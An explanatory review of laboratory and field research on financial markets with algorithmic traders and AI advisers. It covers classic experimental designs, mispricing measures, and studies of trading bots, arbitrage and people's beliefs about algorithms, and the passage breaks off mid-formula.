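# Human traders with algorithmic and AI advisors: evidence from experimental and real markets

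## How laboratory markets measure efficiency, herding and bubbles

In algorithmic trading, computer programs buy and sell financial assets, placing or accepting orders themselves. By 2011 it made up more than 70 per cent of US stock trading volume, according to an estimate that Bao, Nekrasova and colleagues cite in *Algorithmic trading in experimental markets with human traders*, a survey of laboratory research. People trade on the same exchanges, so these are hybrid markets, where people and algorithms trade with each other. Software also advises investors. Robo-advisors are rule-based services that recommend a portfolio and often buy it for the client. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, answer questions about what to buy and when to sell.

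Economists who study these markets want to know whether algorithms bring prices closer to what assets are worth or push them further away, whether traders copy each other more, and how people and programs divide the gains. The answers depend largely on how the algorithm enters the market. It may trade by itself, or a person may operate it, deciding when to switch it on and which strategy it should follow. It may only advise a person who makes the trades. Or traders may change their behaviour merely because they expect algorithms to be present, even if every other trader is human. A finding about one of these situations may not hold in another. For example, a program that steadies prices when it trades could unsettle them if thousands of people took its forecasts as advice.

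Measuring efficiency, herding and bubbles requires a standard for the right price, which real markets do not provide. An economist who finds a share trading far from a model's estimate of its worth cannot tell whether the market or the model is wrong. Eugene Fama described this joint hypothesis problem in 1970. Weitzel, Huber and colleagues (2020), in *Bubbles and Financial Professionals*, note that Fama and Robert Shiller shared a Nobel prize in 2013 despite disagreeing about whether there is much evidence for bubbles.

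In a laboratory, the experimenter decides what an asset pays and so knows its exact fundamental value, which is the expected value of its remaining payments. The experimenter can also randomly assign groups to markets with or without an algorithm and keep everything else the same. Outside the laboratory, trading firms choose where to use their algorithms. If they prefer markets that already work smoothly, a simple comparison of markets with many and few algorithms will make the algorithms look more beneficial than they are.

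Most experiments on algorithms adapt one of four older designs, which economists built to study people.

### Trading with assigned values

Vernon Smith began running classroom markets in 1955 and described them in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962). He divided students at random into buyers and sellers of a fictitious good. Each buyer received a card with the highest price he could pay for one unit, each seller a card with the lowest price he could accept, and nobody saw anyone else's card. While the market was open, any trader could raise a hand and call out a price at any time, and any trader on the other side could accept it. Economists call this trading rule a continuous double auction. A buyer and seller who agreed on a price had a binding contract and dropped out until the next period. After five to ten minutes, Smith closed the market and reopened it with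 the same cards.

In Smith's opening test, the cards held by the eleven buyers ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, and so did those held by the eleven sellers. At a price of $2.00, six buyers and six sellers could trade without a loss, so competitive theory predicts six trades at $2.00. No trader had the information to work this out, yet the average contract price was $1.80 in the first period, $1.86 in the second and within three cents of $2.00 in the remaining three. The scatter of contract prices around the predicted price, which Smith measured as a percentage of that price, fell from 11.8 per cent to 3.5 per cent over the five periods.

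The same cards can be used to compute allocative efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the market realises. A trade between the $3.25 buyer and the $0.75 seller creates $2.50 of gain, however they split it. The best six trades create $7.50. If the buyer with the $1.50 card finds a cheap seller early and the buyer with the $2.50 card is left without a trade, the total drops to $6.50 and efficiency to 87 per cent. Counting trades would miss this loss. Smith pointed out that everyone could trade without any gain at all if each buyer were matched with the seller holding the same value, the $3.25 buyer with the $3.25 seller, the $3.00 buyer with the $3.00 seller and so on.

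Prices moved strongly towards the prediction in eight of Smith's ten tests. When all sellers had the same minimum price of $3.10 on their cards, prices stayed about 20 cents too high. Smith then repeated the test with real money, including five cents for each completed contract, and by the third period every trade took place at $3.10. When only sellers could call out prices, prices fell below the prediction after the first period and did not settle. The design is otherwise dependable, which makes it suitable for measuring how algorithms and people divide the gains from trade, since the total is known and prices soon settle. It is almost useless for studying bubbles, because Smith's buyers could not resell and so had no reason to pay more than the good was worth to them.

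### An asset that traders can resell

Resale came in with Smith, Suchanek and Williams (1988), in *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets*. Their traders start with some cash and some shares and trade in a double auction for 15 periods. At the end of each period every share pays the same dividend, which chance sets at 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents with equal probability, or 24 cents on average. After the fifteenth dividend the share is worthless. A share in period t therefore has 15 − t + 1 dividends still to come, and its fundamental value is

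24 × (15 − t + 1) cents,

which is 360 cents in the first period, 336 in the second and 24 in the last. The experimenters announce this figure to everyone before each period, and at the end they pay each trader's cash holdings, with dividends and trading profits included, in real money.

Since all traders have the same information, theory predicts prices close to the announced value. Smith and his co-authors saw bubbles in 14 of 22 experiments. Porter and Smith reviewed 72 such markets in *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory*. First-time traders typically push the price to two or three times the announced value in a boom of ten or eleven periods, the shares change hands five or six times, and the price crashes by period 15. Bubbles are much smaller when traders have experience. Their average height, on a normalised scale, was 1.21 across nineteen markets of first-time traders, 0.75 when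 groups returned for a second session (only four markets) and 0.10 when they returned for a third (only three markets).

Porter and Smith concluded that telling all traders a share's value does not make them all expect trades at that value. A trader who fully understands the dividends may still buy at twice the value, hoping to sell for more. Uncertainty about the dividends does not drive the boom, since bubbles were about as large when each share paid a fixed 24 cents. Traders' price forecasts lagged the market by one period and missed its turning points.

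The bubbles may also arise because participants don't understand an asset that loses value every period. Experiments by Michael Kirchler, Jürgen Huber and co-authors, which Bao, Hommes and Makarewicz (2015) summarise in *Bubble Formation and (In)Efficient Markets in Learning-to-Forecast and -optimise Experiments*, support this explanation. The bubbles vanished when the value stayed constant, and also when the value still fell but the experimenters described the shares as stock in a gold mine that was running out. A program that trades at the announced value might therefore improve prices in the 1988 market largely by correcting a misunderstanding that few holders of ordinary shares have. The 1988 design is still the most common in the field. Stefan Palan's *A Review of Research into Smith, Suchanek and Williams Markets* drew on 33 published articles and 25 working papers.

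### Prices built from forecasts

In a learning-to-forecast experiment people do not trade at all. They predict, and a computer trades for them. Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2005), in *Coordination of Expectations in Asset Pricing Experiments*, built the version on which most later asset-market studies rest. Six participants act as advisers to pension funds. At the start of period t each of them forecasts the price in period t + 1, knowing only past prices and their own past forecasts. The funds can hold a safe asset that pays 5 per cent interest or a risky one that pays an average dividend of 3. Each fund's program buys more of the risky asset the higher its adviser's forecast, and the computer then finds the price at which the funds' purchases and sales cancel out. Leaving aside a small random disturbance, that price is

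price = (mean forecast + mean dividend) / (1 + r) = (mean forecast + 3) / 1.05.

The cycle repeats, usually for about 50 periods, and the experimenter pays participants for accuracy. If everyone forecasts the fundamental value, the price must equal their forecast. Setting the price equal to the mean forecast in the equation gives this value, 3 / 0.05 = 60.

Other shared forecasts also come almost true. If all six advisers say 80, the price is 83 / 1.05, or 79.05. Under the payment rule that Bao, Hommes and Makarewicz used, this error of less than one unit reduces the reward by about 2 per cent of the maximum. Economists call this positive feedback, because higher expectations raise the price, which confirms the expectations. *Experiments on Expectations in Macroeconomics and Finance* (Assenza, Bao and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that isolates its effect. In some groups the price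 rose with the mean forecast, and in others it fell by the same amount. The equilibrium price was 60 under both rules. The price settled there quickly under the falling rule, but under the rising rule the participants agreed on a wrong price and stayed away from 60.

Participants often agree on a trend. A trend-following forecaster expects a recent price movement to continue. One rule that fits many participants well adds 1.3 times the last price change to the last price, so a rise from 60 to 65 produces a forecast of 71.5. The 2005 markets also gave some weight to a programmed trader that always forecast 60. In a 2008 experiment, Hommes and co-authors ran the markets without this trader, and the price sometimes passed ten times the fundamental value before it crashed.

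The participants in these markets could not see one another's forecasts and coordinated only through the price. John Muth, who introduced the theory of rational expectations in 1961, wrote that individual errors hardly matter for the market as long as they are not strongly correlated. The learning-to-forecast market measures how correlated these errors become, so it is the most relevant design for studying what happens when many investors hold the same forecast.

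Bao, Hommes and Makarewicz later tested whether bubbles in forecasting markets arise because a computer does the trading. They compared groups that only forecast, groups that only chose quantities to buy or sell, and groups that did both. The asset's fundamental value was constant at 66. Mispricing was larger when participants chose quantities, and in some markets the price peaked at more than three times the fundamental value. Anufriev, Neunhoeffer and Tuinstra (2026), in *Time pressure reduces financial bubbles*, ran the forecasting market for around 150 periods instead of 50. Given enough time to think, participants produced the familiar bubbles early on, but these became smaller and rarer as the session continued, with occasional relapses. Results from 50 periods may therefore describe people who are still learning.

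### Trading in turn on private signals

Herding means following other traders' choices against one's own private information. A price far above value does not show herding, since traders may all have made the same mistake separately. To detect herding, an experimenter has to know what each trader privately knew, and sequential trading experiments are designed so that the experimenter does.

The experimenter randomly sets an asset's value at 0 or 100, with equal probability, and keeps it secret. Traders then act one at a time. Each trader sees all earlier trades and a private signal that is correct with a probability of, say, 70 per cent, and may buy one share, sell one share or pass. After the last trade, the experimenter reveals the value and pays everyone accordingly.

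Suppose first that the price stays at 50. The first trader sees a good signal, puts the asset's expected value at 70 and buys. The second also sees a good signal and buys. The third sees a bad signal. Two good signals and one bad one leave the odds at 7 to 3 in favour of the high value, an expected value of 70, so the third trader should buy despite the bad signal. The fourth trader can work out that the third would have bought whatever the signal, and so learns nothing from the purchase. This is the start of an information cascade, a run of trades in which people ignore their private information, so that their trades reveal nothing new. With a probability of 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, the first two signals are both wrong and every trader trades in the wrong direction.

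If a market maker instead raises the price after each purchase to the expected value implied by the trades so far, the price after two purchases is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84. The third trader, with the same bad signal and the same estimate of 70, should now sell. The price already reflects the information in earlier trades, so rational traders in this version always follow their private signals and never herd.

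The herding rate measures how often traders follow the crowd when earlier trades point one way and their own signal points the other. In the version with a moving price, following the crowd against one's signal always departs from rational play. Economists have since run the experiment with financial professionals and, more recently, with language models as traders. Stock exchange records do not allow the same count, because a run of purchases may equally mean that many investors read the same news.

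### Measuring the distance from value

Studies of bubbles usually measure mispricing, the gap between price and fundamental value, in two ways that allow comparison across markets with different fundamental values and lengths. Relative absolute deviation (RAD) is the average absolute difference between each period's average price and its fundamental value, divided by the average fundamental value over all periods. Relative deviation (RD) is calculated the same way but keeps the sign of each difference, so overpricing and underpricing offset each other.

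Take a market of four periods in which the fundamental value falls by 24 each time:

| Period | Fundamental value | Price | Price minus value | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 70 | −26 | 26 |
| 2 | 72 | 90 | +18 | 18 |
| 3 | 48 | 80 | +32 | 32 |
| 4 | 24 | 30 | +6 | 6 |
| Average | 60 | 67.5 | +7.5 | 20.5 |

RAD is 20.5 / 60, or 0.34, and RD is 7.5 / 60, or 0.125. On average the price missed the value by 34 per cent and lay 12.5 per cent above it. Reporting only RD would hide most of the mispricing, because the underpriced opening period offsets part of the later boom. Dividing by the average value across all periods also prevents the last periods from dominating. The miss of 6 in period 4 is a quarter of that period's value, but it is a small error in money.

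Both measures have limitations. Restating the same four prices as shares per unit of money lowers RAD from 0.34 to 0.27, although the trades are the same. The measures also ignore the order in which the prices occur. Many studies therefore add the amplitude, which Huber, Bindra and Kleinlercher define in their *Appendix to 'Design-features of bubble-prone experimental asset markets with a constant FV'* as the highest relative overpricing minus the lowest relative price before it. In the example, the price climbs from 27 per cent below value to 67 per cent above it, an amplitude of 0.94.

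Bubble counts are harder to compare than any of these measures. A bubble is a sustained rise of the price far above the fundamental value, but researchers use different thresholds for "far above". In their 2008 experiment, Hommes and co-authors defined a bubble as lasting from the first period in which the price exceeded the fundamental value until the price peaked, and they found bubbles in five of six markets. A stricter threshold would give a smaller count from the same prices.

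### From the laboratory to real markets

A randomised experiment can establish that adding an algorithm, or changing what traders believe about algorithms, caused a change in prices under the conditions of that experiment. It can also refute a general claim. The 1988 markets, for example, are evidence against the claim that public knowledge of an asset's value rules out bubbles. An experiment does not establish how large an effect would be on a real exchange, because laboratory markets often have six to a dozen traders, no outside news and modest stakes. Participants in the 2026 forecasting experiment earned €27.64 on average for about two hours.

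Even the direction of mispricing can depend on the design. Duffy, Jiang and Xie (2021) let people trade assets with no fixed end date and found that prices averaged about 40 per cent of the fundamental value. The 15-period asset typically trades far above its fundamental value, so an algorithm that sells overpriced assets would have many chances to trade in that market but none in the market with no fixed end date.

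A common objection to these experiments is that students are not traders. Porter and Smith reported that business people, corporate executives and securities dealers produced much the same bubbles, but Weitzel and colleagues reply that the two early markets with business people and dealers are too few to support any conclusion. They ran 116 markets with 412 financial professionals and 502 students. A quarter of the professionals' markets had a bubble when the design encouraged one, through plentiful cash at the start or cash added over time. None did when the design discouraged bubbles, through short selling or scarce cash. Professionals priced the asset better than students in the bubble-prone markets, and markets with four of each, where everyone knew the mixture, did about as well as markets of professionals alone. Each design change moved prices in the same direction for both groups,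 though by less for the professionals. On this evidence, student experiments are a fair guide to whether something makes prices better or worse, but they probably exaggerate the size of the effect.

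## Algorithms that trade alongside people

After the stock market crash of 1987, newspapers and most investigators blamed program trading. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, recalls doubting this and designing a course at Carnegie Mellon University to learn how trading programs make money in a double auction. His students, mostly MBA candidates, first traded by hand in a market of Vernon Smith's type, with six buyers and six sellers. Theory predicted a price between $82 and $86, and prices quickly settled in the low eighties. Each student then wrote a program, and the twelve programs traded in the same market. Their prices started near $100, the middle of the permitted range of $0 to $200, and also moved into the predicted band. They fluctuated more than the students' prices had, and the programs made many more bids and offers for each trade.

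### Random traders and the rules of the auction

The students also wanted to compete against their teacher's program, so Sunder and Dhananjay Gode wrote one with a single line of code. When selling, it asks a random price between the unit's cost and $200, and when buying, it bids a random price between zero and the unit's value. Every price in the range is equally likely. The program has no memory, ignores other traders' offers and does not seek profit. Its only restriction is that it never proposes a price at which it would lose money.

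Twelve copies of this program produced more erratic prices than the students or their programs had, but the prices still approached the prediction. The market realised around 99 per cent of the possible gains from trade, virtually the same as the market of students. Sunder and Gode spent months looking for an error in their software and found many bugs, but none that changed the result. They named the programs zero-intelligence traders and reported the experiment in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993). When they removed the restriction on losses and let the programs draw any price in the range, prices did not settle at all.

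The rules of the auction explain most of this. In Smith's market, a buyer with a $3.25 card can bid up to $3.25, while a buyer with a $1.50 card can bid no more than $1.50. If both bid at random, the buyer with the lower card makes the higher bid only 23 per cent of the time, and can never trade with a seller whose cost is above $1.50. Since the auction matches the highest bid with the lowest offer, it tends to leave out the buyers who value the good least and the sellers with the highest costs, even if the traders bid without thinking. Gode and Sunder checked this with a simplified model in which one buyer and one seller should trade, but an unlimited number of worse-placed traders may trade first. Even in the worst case, the market realises about 80 per cent of the possible gains on average.

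High efficiency in a double auction is therefore weak evidence that the traders are clever. If people, or even random programs, already capture 99 per cent of the gains in such a market, a better program can hardly increase the total. It can mainly change how traders divide the gains.

Dave Cliff, a computer scientist, showed in 1997 that the random traders' success with prices depends on the market Gode and Sunder chose. Suppose every seller has a cost of $1, every buyer a value of $3, and there are more buyers than sellers. Competition among buyers should push the price up to $3. Random traders do not respond to competition, so they keep trading at scattered prices between $1 and $3. Every sale still creates a gain of $2, but the buyers keep far more of it than theory predicts. Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, a 2011 review that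 Cliff co-wrote for the British government, describes this result and notes that some of Smith's 1962 market designs produce the same failure.

### How the adaptive programs set their prices

Cliff's remedy was the zero-intelligence-plus trader, or ZIP. Each ZIP trader has a profit margin, which a seller adds to its cost and a buyer subtracts from its value. With a margin of 10 per cent, a seller with a cost of $2.00 asks $2.20, and a buyer with a value of $2.00 bids $1.80. The trader applies a short list of if-then rules to recent bids, offers and trades to decide whether to raise or lower its margin, and a learning formula sets the size of the change. Roughly, the margin rises after success and falls after failure. In markets made up of ZIP traders, prices converge much as they do among people.

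In 1998, Steve Gjerstad and John Dickhaut published a program that does more calculation, now called GD after their initials. It uses recent bids and offers, accepted or not, to estimate how likely the market is to accept each possible price. It then multiplies each probability by the profit at that price and picks the price with the highest result. For a seller with a cost of $2.00, an 80 per cent chance of selling at $2.50 gives an expected profit of 40 cents and a 30 per cent chance of selling at $3.00 gives 30 cents, so the program offers to sell at $2.50.

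ZIP and GD traders are liquidity makers, meaning that they post standing offers, or limit orders, that others can accept. Liquidity takers use market orders, which accept the best price already posted. The best-known taker in this literature is Kaplan's sniper, a program that Todd Kaplan entered in a tournament at the Santa Fe Institute in 1990 and 1991. It waits until an offer is better than any price of the previous period, the gap between the best bid and the best offer is small, or time has almost run out, and then accepts if the profit exceeds a set minimum. It beat the other entries, about thirty in all, including far more complex ones, but it depends on other traders to find the right price. If every trader is a sniper, nobody posts an offer and there is almost no trading until the last moments of the period.

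### People against programs

*Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction* (Das, Hanson and colleagues, 2001), a study done at IBM, was the first to let people and trading programs trade in the same double auction. Six people traded with six programs, with three buyers and three sellers in each group. Because the programs could act faster than any person, the researchers made them pause between actions, for about one second in the fast version and five seconds in the slow one. They ran only six sessions, four with a modified GD program and two with ZIP.

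The programs outperformed the people in all six. According to Foresight, people earned on average 87.6 per cent of what they would have earned if every trade had taken place at the equilibrium price, and the programs earned 102.6 per cent. Bao and colleagues put the difference in trading gains at about 20 per cent. In the experiment's currency, the Foresight averages imply that the people fell about 1,040 units short of their benchmark while the programs exceeded theirs by about 260. The programs therefore captured only about a quarter of the people's shortfall. No one earned the rest, because some mutually beneficial trades did not happen or the wrong traders made them.

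That waste surprised the IBM team, since people and programs had each come close to full efficiency when they traded separately. In the mixed markets, prices stayed away from equilibrium, and the programs tended to trade with each other before they traded with people. Gjerstad later ran mixed markets with people and GD traders that did not have this problem, and they usually realised more than 99.5 per cent of the possible gains. Programs that waited longer before revising their prices earned the most, followed by those that waited less. People earned the least, mainly because the human sellers did badly.

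For ten years nobody replicated the IBM experiment. Then De Luca and Cliff (2011), in *Human-Agent Auction Interactions*, tested newer programs in the same kind of market and again found that the programs beat people. IBM's design, like Smith's, gave all traders their orders at the start of each period. But in another set of experiments in the Foresight review, orders arrived gradually, as they do on an exchange, and the programs' advantage was no longer clear.

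Whether people or programs do better also depends on who is on each side of the market. Peng and co-authors (2020), whose results Bao and colleagues summarise, varied the speed of ZIP trading programs and the make-up of each side. Fast programs beat people when both sides had the same mix of people and programs, apparently because the programs took cheap offers before human buyers could react. People earned more than fast programs in the other markets, such as those with programs on one side and people on the other. People also did better than slow programs when there were as many buyers as sellers, but slow programs did better in markets with market power, where one side had far fewer traders than the other.

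A program that revises its price every second can worsen the prices at which it trades. When six fast ZIP sellers faced six human buyers, prices approached equilibrium from below, which favoured the buyers. Gjerstad saw the same problem in his impatient traders, whose constant new offers moved the price against them.

People may do better against trading programs in turmoil than in normal trading. In an experiment by Feldman and Friedman (2010), with markets of up to thirty traders, people generally earned less than the programs but sometimes outperformed them during crashes. The people also made small markets of five humans and five programs less stable.

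### The speed at which people drop out

The IBM programs paused so that people could keep up. Cartlidge and Cliff examined the effect of shorter pauses in *Modelling complex financial markets using real-time human-agent trading experiments* and in an earlier study from 2013. According to Bao and colleagues, Cartlidge and Cliff's programs waited 0.1, 1, 5 or 10 seconds between actions. The programs' lead over people did not grow steadily as the pauses got shorter. It was large at 0.1 seconds, smaller at 1 second than at 5, and small again at 10.

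Cartlidge and Cliff argue that while prices move slowly enough for people to react to an offer before it disappears, people trade with both people and programs. Beyond a threshold, offers disappear before a person can accept them and programs trade mainly with other programs, a change they call a robot phase transition. They also found that very fast programs can lower the efficiency of the market, whereas markets that contain only programs are almost perfectly efficient. Bao and colleagues suggest that the result may help to explain flash crashes, the sudden collapses and recoveries of prices on real exchanges, though a laboratory market for one good with assigned values is quite different from a stock exchange.

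### Arbitrage between twin assets

Many fast programs on real exchanges practice arbitrage. They look for two inconsistent prices, then buy the cheaper asset and sell the more expensive one, without trying to judge what either is worth. *Arbitrage bots in experimental asset markets* (Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat, 2023) cites a measurement from 2014 across eleven US exchanges that found 69 such opportunities per share per day among 495 large companies, each lasting 0.87 seconds.

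To study the effect on prices, they built a market with two related assets, each with ten periods to run. Asset A pays the random dividend of the 1988 bubble experiments, 24 cash units on average. Asset B pays whatever A pays plus a fixed 24. With t dividends still to come, A is worth 24t and B is worth 48t. People may disagree about these values if they dislike risk, but they cannot reasonably disagree about the difference. A share of B always pays exactly 24t more than a share of A, so

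price of B − price of A = 24t.

Under the law of one price, assets with identical payoffs should trade at the same price. Up to nine people traded in each experimental market, each starting with 1,300 cash units and four shares of each asset. Within limits, they could borrow cash and sell shares they did not own, so they could exploit violations of the law themselves, though earlier experiments had shown that people generally don't.

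Angerer and colleagues compared markets without a bot to markets with one of three bots. The fast bot takes liquidity by accepting existing offers. For example, when five dividends remain, B is worth 120 more than A. If someone bids 260 for B while someone else offers A at 125, the bot immediately sells B and buys A. It receives a net 135, owes 120 more in dividends than it will collect, and keeps a risk-free profit of 15. The slow bot makes the same trade only if the opportunity still exists after people have taken four more actions in the market.

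The third bot mostly creates its own opportunities by posting offers. If a person bids 100 for A in the same situation, the bot takes the matching price for B, 220, subtracts a random profit margin between 0 and 60, and posts the result as its own bid for B. With a margin of 20, it bids 200. If somebody sells it a share of B at that price, it immediately sells a share of A to the person bidding 100. It has spent a net 100 for an extra 120 in dividends. The bot posts its bid only if it would be the highest for B, so people selling B get a better price than they would without the bot.

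None of the three bots uses the fundamental value of either asset, only the difference between the two. The researchers ran 40 sessions with 344 participants, and each group traded in three successive markets. In the table, the gap between twins is the average percentage by which the price of B differed from the price implied by A. Mispricing is the relative absolute deviation from fundamental value, as defined in the previous section.

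| | No bot | Slow taker | Fast taker | Liquidity provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between twins | 32.0% | 18.2% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| Mispricing of A | 0.379 | 0.311 | 0.386 | 0.341 |
| Mispricing of B | 0.382 | 0.251 | 0.289 | 0.217 |
| Bot's trades per period | – | 1.0 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Bot's gain per market | – | 329 | 993 | 1,220 |

All three bots narrowed the gap between the twins, and the liquidity provider narrowed it the most. The evidence is a little weaker for the slow bot, whose p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if the bot had no effect) was 0.066, compared with 0.043 for the fast bot and 0.001 for the liquidity provider.

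The difference between the two prices can be right even when neither price is close to the asset's value. If A trades at 200 and B at 320 when they are worth 120 and 240, the law of one price holds exactly, but both assets are overpriced by 80. The two liquidity takers had no reliable effect on mispricing. The liquidity provider reduced it, clearly for B (p = 0.003) and less certainly for A (p = 0.058). For A, average mispricing was slightly higher with the liquidity provider than with the slow bot, so the result is solid only for B.

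Angerer and colleagues did not expect this improvement and had no theory that predicted it. They attribute it to the bot's standing offers, which they say added to buying pressure when the market traded below value and to selling pressure when it traded above. The experiment did not test this explanation separately. The bot also made prices less volatile within a period and raised the number of trades per asset from 9 to 14 a period.

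In this experiment, every unit a bot earned was one that human traders lost, because the dividends were the same whoever held the shares and trading created no overall gains. Even the 1,220 units the liquidity provider earned came to less than 30 per cent of one person's starting portfolio, which was worth 4,180 on average, and nine people shared the loss. The fast and slow arbitrage bots improved prices by the same amount, but the fast one took three times as much from people.

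Some human traders earned much more than others, and the bots did not change this pattern. People earned more if they did well on questions that invite a quick wrong answer, such as how much a hat costs if a hat and a suit together cost $110 and the suit costs $100 more than the hat. The answer is $5. People earned less if they bought and sold a lot within the same period or mostly accepted other people's prices. The presence of a bot did not disproportionately hurt traders who did either of these things.

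### When arbitrage pushes prices the wrong way

An earlier experiment by Thomas Rietz (2005), which Bao and colleagues describe, shows that arbitrage can also make individual prices worse. Participants traded a green and a blue asset. At the end of each period the experimenter drew a ball from a bag of 14 green and 6 blue balls. The asset of that colour paid 50 cents and the other paid nothing, so the green asset had an expected value of 35 cents and the blue one 15 cents. Anyone could buy a pair, one of each colour, from the experimenter for 50 cents or sell a pair back at the same price.

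Rietz's program checked whether the prices of the two assets added up to 50 cents. If people were bidding 38 cents for green and 20 for blue, it bought a pair for 50 and sold the two assets for 58. These sales lowered the sum of the prices, which was usually too high without the program. But the program could not identify which of the two prices was wrong. Prices of 28 cents for green and 22 for blue also add up to 50, so the program would not correct them. In the markets with the program, green ended up too cheap and blue too expensive compared with their expected payments, and participants held less diversified portfolios. Trading volume and volatility rose, and the program took part in most of the trades.

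As far as the survey describes it, Rietz's program only took liquidity or exchanged pairs with the experimenter, so his result does not contradict the liquidity provider's effect on B. Both experiments support the narrower claim that arbitrage corrects the relation between prices. One exception is Grossklags and Schmidt (2006), who used a bundle of five assets instead of two. Their arbitrage program took part in about one in five trades but did not make prices more consistent.

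### Who keeps the gains from trade

In the twin-asset market, trading could only move money from one participant to another. On a real exchange, both sides can gain, for instance when an investor who needs cash sells to one who wants to save. Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2023), in *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare*, designed a market that allows such gains and also lets algorithms exploit their speed.

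A share pays either 20 or 80 at the end of the round, with equal probability. Five of the eight traders receive an extra 10 for each share they hold. Total earnings therefore rise by 10 whenever one of the other three sells a share to one of these five. Those three start with 20 shares in total, so trading can raise total earnings by at most 200 per round.

Before any news, the share is worth 50 on average to one group and 60 to the other, so a price between 50 and 60 benefits both sides. Trading lasts 100 seconds. Between 40 and 60 seconds in, the screen shows whether the share will pay 20 or 80. After good news, a price between 80 and 90 benefits both sides, and after bad news, a price between 20 and 30 does.

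One of the three traders without the bonus is much larger than the others, with 12 shares and 1,200 units of cash. A person plays this role in the comparison markets and an algorithm plays it in the rest, while the other seven traders are always people. Participants knew when a computer played the large trader but not how it traded. Thirty groups, ten for each version, played 20 rounds each, for a total of 600 markets.

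The market-order algorithm never posts a price. It accepts any offer that it calculates will be profitable, and it rechecks all standing offers the moment news arrives. Suppose a person has bid 50 for a share, and bad news lowers the algorithm's estimate of the share's value to 20. The algorithm sells at 50, gaining 30, before the person can withdraw the outdated bid, which traders call stale.

The limit-order algorithm always has one offer to sell and one to buy, as long as it has the shares and cash. It starts by asking 5 more than its valuation of the share and bidding 5 less. If someone else asks a lower price, it undercuts that price by 1, but it never asks less than 1 above its valuation. With a valuation of 50, it asks 55, moves to 53 if a competitor asks 54, and goes no lower than 51. It does the same in reverse when buying.

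| | Human market | Market-order algorithm | Limit-order algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible gains realised | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Trades at prices that suit both sides | 51% | 65% | 75% |
| Price volatility, against human market | – | −47% | −64% |
| Earnings of the seven small traders per round, against human market | – | −86 | +2 |
| Average payoff, low scorers | 604 | 609 | 623 |
| Average payoff, high scorers | 657 | 628 | 647 |

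The limit-order algorithm raised total earnings by about 52 units a round. Nearly all of this went to the algorithm, which earned about 50 units more than the person it replaced. The seven people's increase of 2 is too small to distinguish from zero. The rise from 35 to 43 per cent with the market-order algorithm could be chance, but the people's loss of 86 units could not. That loss is only 2 per cent of their total payoff, most of which they held from the start, but 43 per cent of the gains that trading could have created.

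Corgnet and colleagues traced the loss to trades in the second after the news. The market-order algorithm added about 2.5 such trades a round, nearly all at the expense of people with stale offers, and these trades account for 93 per cent of the loss. People learned to protect themselves, and such trades became less common in later rounds.

The experiment's design explains some of the limit-order algorithm's success. The algorithm always had exact information on what the share was worth to it, and its selling prices always fell within the range that suits both buyer and seller. A market maker on a real exchange has to estimate the value and can be wrong. Comparing the two algorithms is more informative, because both had the same information and speed. The market-order algorithm earned 49 per cent more than the limit-order one, counting only profits above the starting portfolio. A fund that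 cared only about its own profit would therefore choose the market-order algorithm, even though it hurts human traders and adds little to total gains.

The table groups traders by their scores on four questions of the hat-and-suit kind, and low scorers answered none correctly. High scorers earned 9 per cent more than low scorers in the human markets, but only 3 per cent more in the markets with algorithms. Corgnet and colleagues present this as an advantage of algorithms for unsophisticated traders, but the averages suggest a more modest conclusion. Low scorers earned 20 units more with the limit-order algorithm, which is weak evidence of a gain (p = 0.073), and 6 units more with the market-order algorithm, which is no evidence of one (p = 0.656). With the market-order algorithm, the gap closed mainly because high scorers earned 29 units less.

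Trading less seems to have protected the low scorers. They made about six trades a round in the human markets, five with the limit-order algorithm and four with the market-order one. High scorers traded about as often as they had in the human markets, but they dealt with the algorithm more often and made more trades at an expected loss. Such trades rose from 23 per cent of their total in human markets to 36 per cent against the market-order algorithm.

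The market-order algorithm improved the market by the usual measures, since more trades took place at sensible prices and volatility fell by almost half, but the human traders lost money. Research on real exchanges mostly relies on these measures because nobody can observe what a share is worth to each investor. A finding that algorithms improved prices therefore doesn't show whether human traders gained.

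Both experiments also had only one algorithm in each market, so neither tested competition between algorithms. Angerer and colleagues expect that several liquidity-providing bots would compete away part of their profit and improve prices further, leaving more for human traders.

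## How people trade when they expect algorithms

Most experiments with trading programs don't separate the effect of the program's orders on prices from any change in how people trade because they know about the program. In Corgnet and colleagues' market, for instance, participants knew when a computer played the large trader, so this knowledge may have caused part of the change in prices. To measure the effect of belief alone, an experimenter has to make people expect an algorithm that never trades.

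### A belief without an algorithm

Farjam and Kirchkamp ran such an experiment in Jena, Germany, and reported it in *Bubbles in Hybrid Markets* (2015; journal version 2018). They had one group of participants write the description of the algorithm that another group would read. With no description, each participant would have imagined a different program, and if the researchers had written it themselves, they would have imposed their own expectations.

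Twelve people traded in markets of the 1988 type, where the share loses value every period. Afterwards they answered four questions in at most two sentences each: how a computer program would trade in this market, how it would differ from a human trader, how it would affect the market, and how it would change their own trading. The researchers merged words with similar meanings, such as "strict" and "rigorous", dropped words that occurred only once, and made a word cloud from the rest. Green words described what a program would do and red words what it would not do.

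Then 216 new participants saw the cloud. The researchers explained how they had made it and said that they had programmed an algorithmic trader to match it. They randomly divided the participants into 36 markets of six traders, twelve markets of each kind:

- In the humans-only markets, participants learned that no algorithm would trade.
- In the possible-algorithm markets, participants learned that an algorithm might trade, but none did.
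- In the remaining markets, participants received the same message, and an algorithm replaced one of the six people. It offered its shares at the fundamental value and bid less than that for more.

The markets with a real algorithm existed only to make the message true. Participants also knew that a person who did not trade would receive the algorithm's earnings, so they had no reason to treat the algorithm less generously than a human. Since everyone had seen the cloud, the humans-only and possible-algorithm markets differed only in whether people could rule out an algorithm.

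Prices stayed closer to the fundamental value when people could not rule it out. Farjam and Kirchkamp calculated the average gap between price and value at each moment of the 15 periods, then estimated how far each kind of market departed from this average. Leaving out the terms for the traders' overconfidence and attitudes to risk and loss, their model is

gap = (1 + β) × average gap at that moment.

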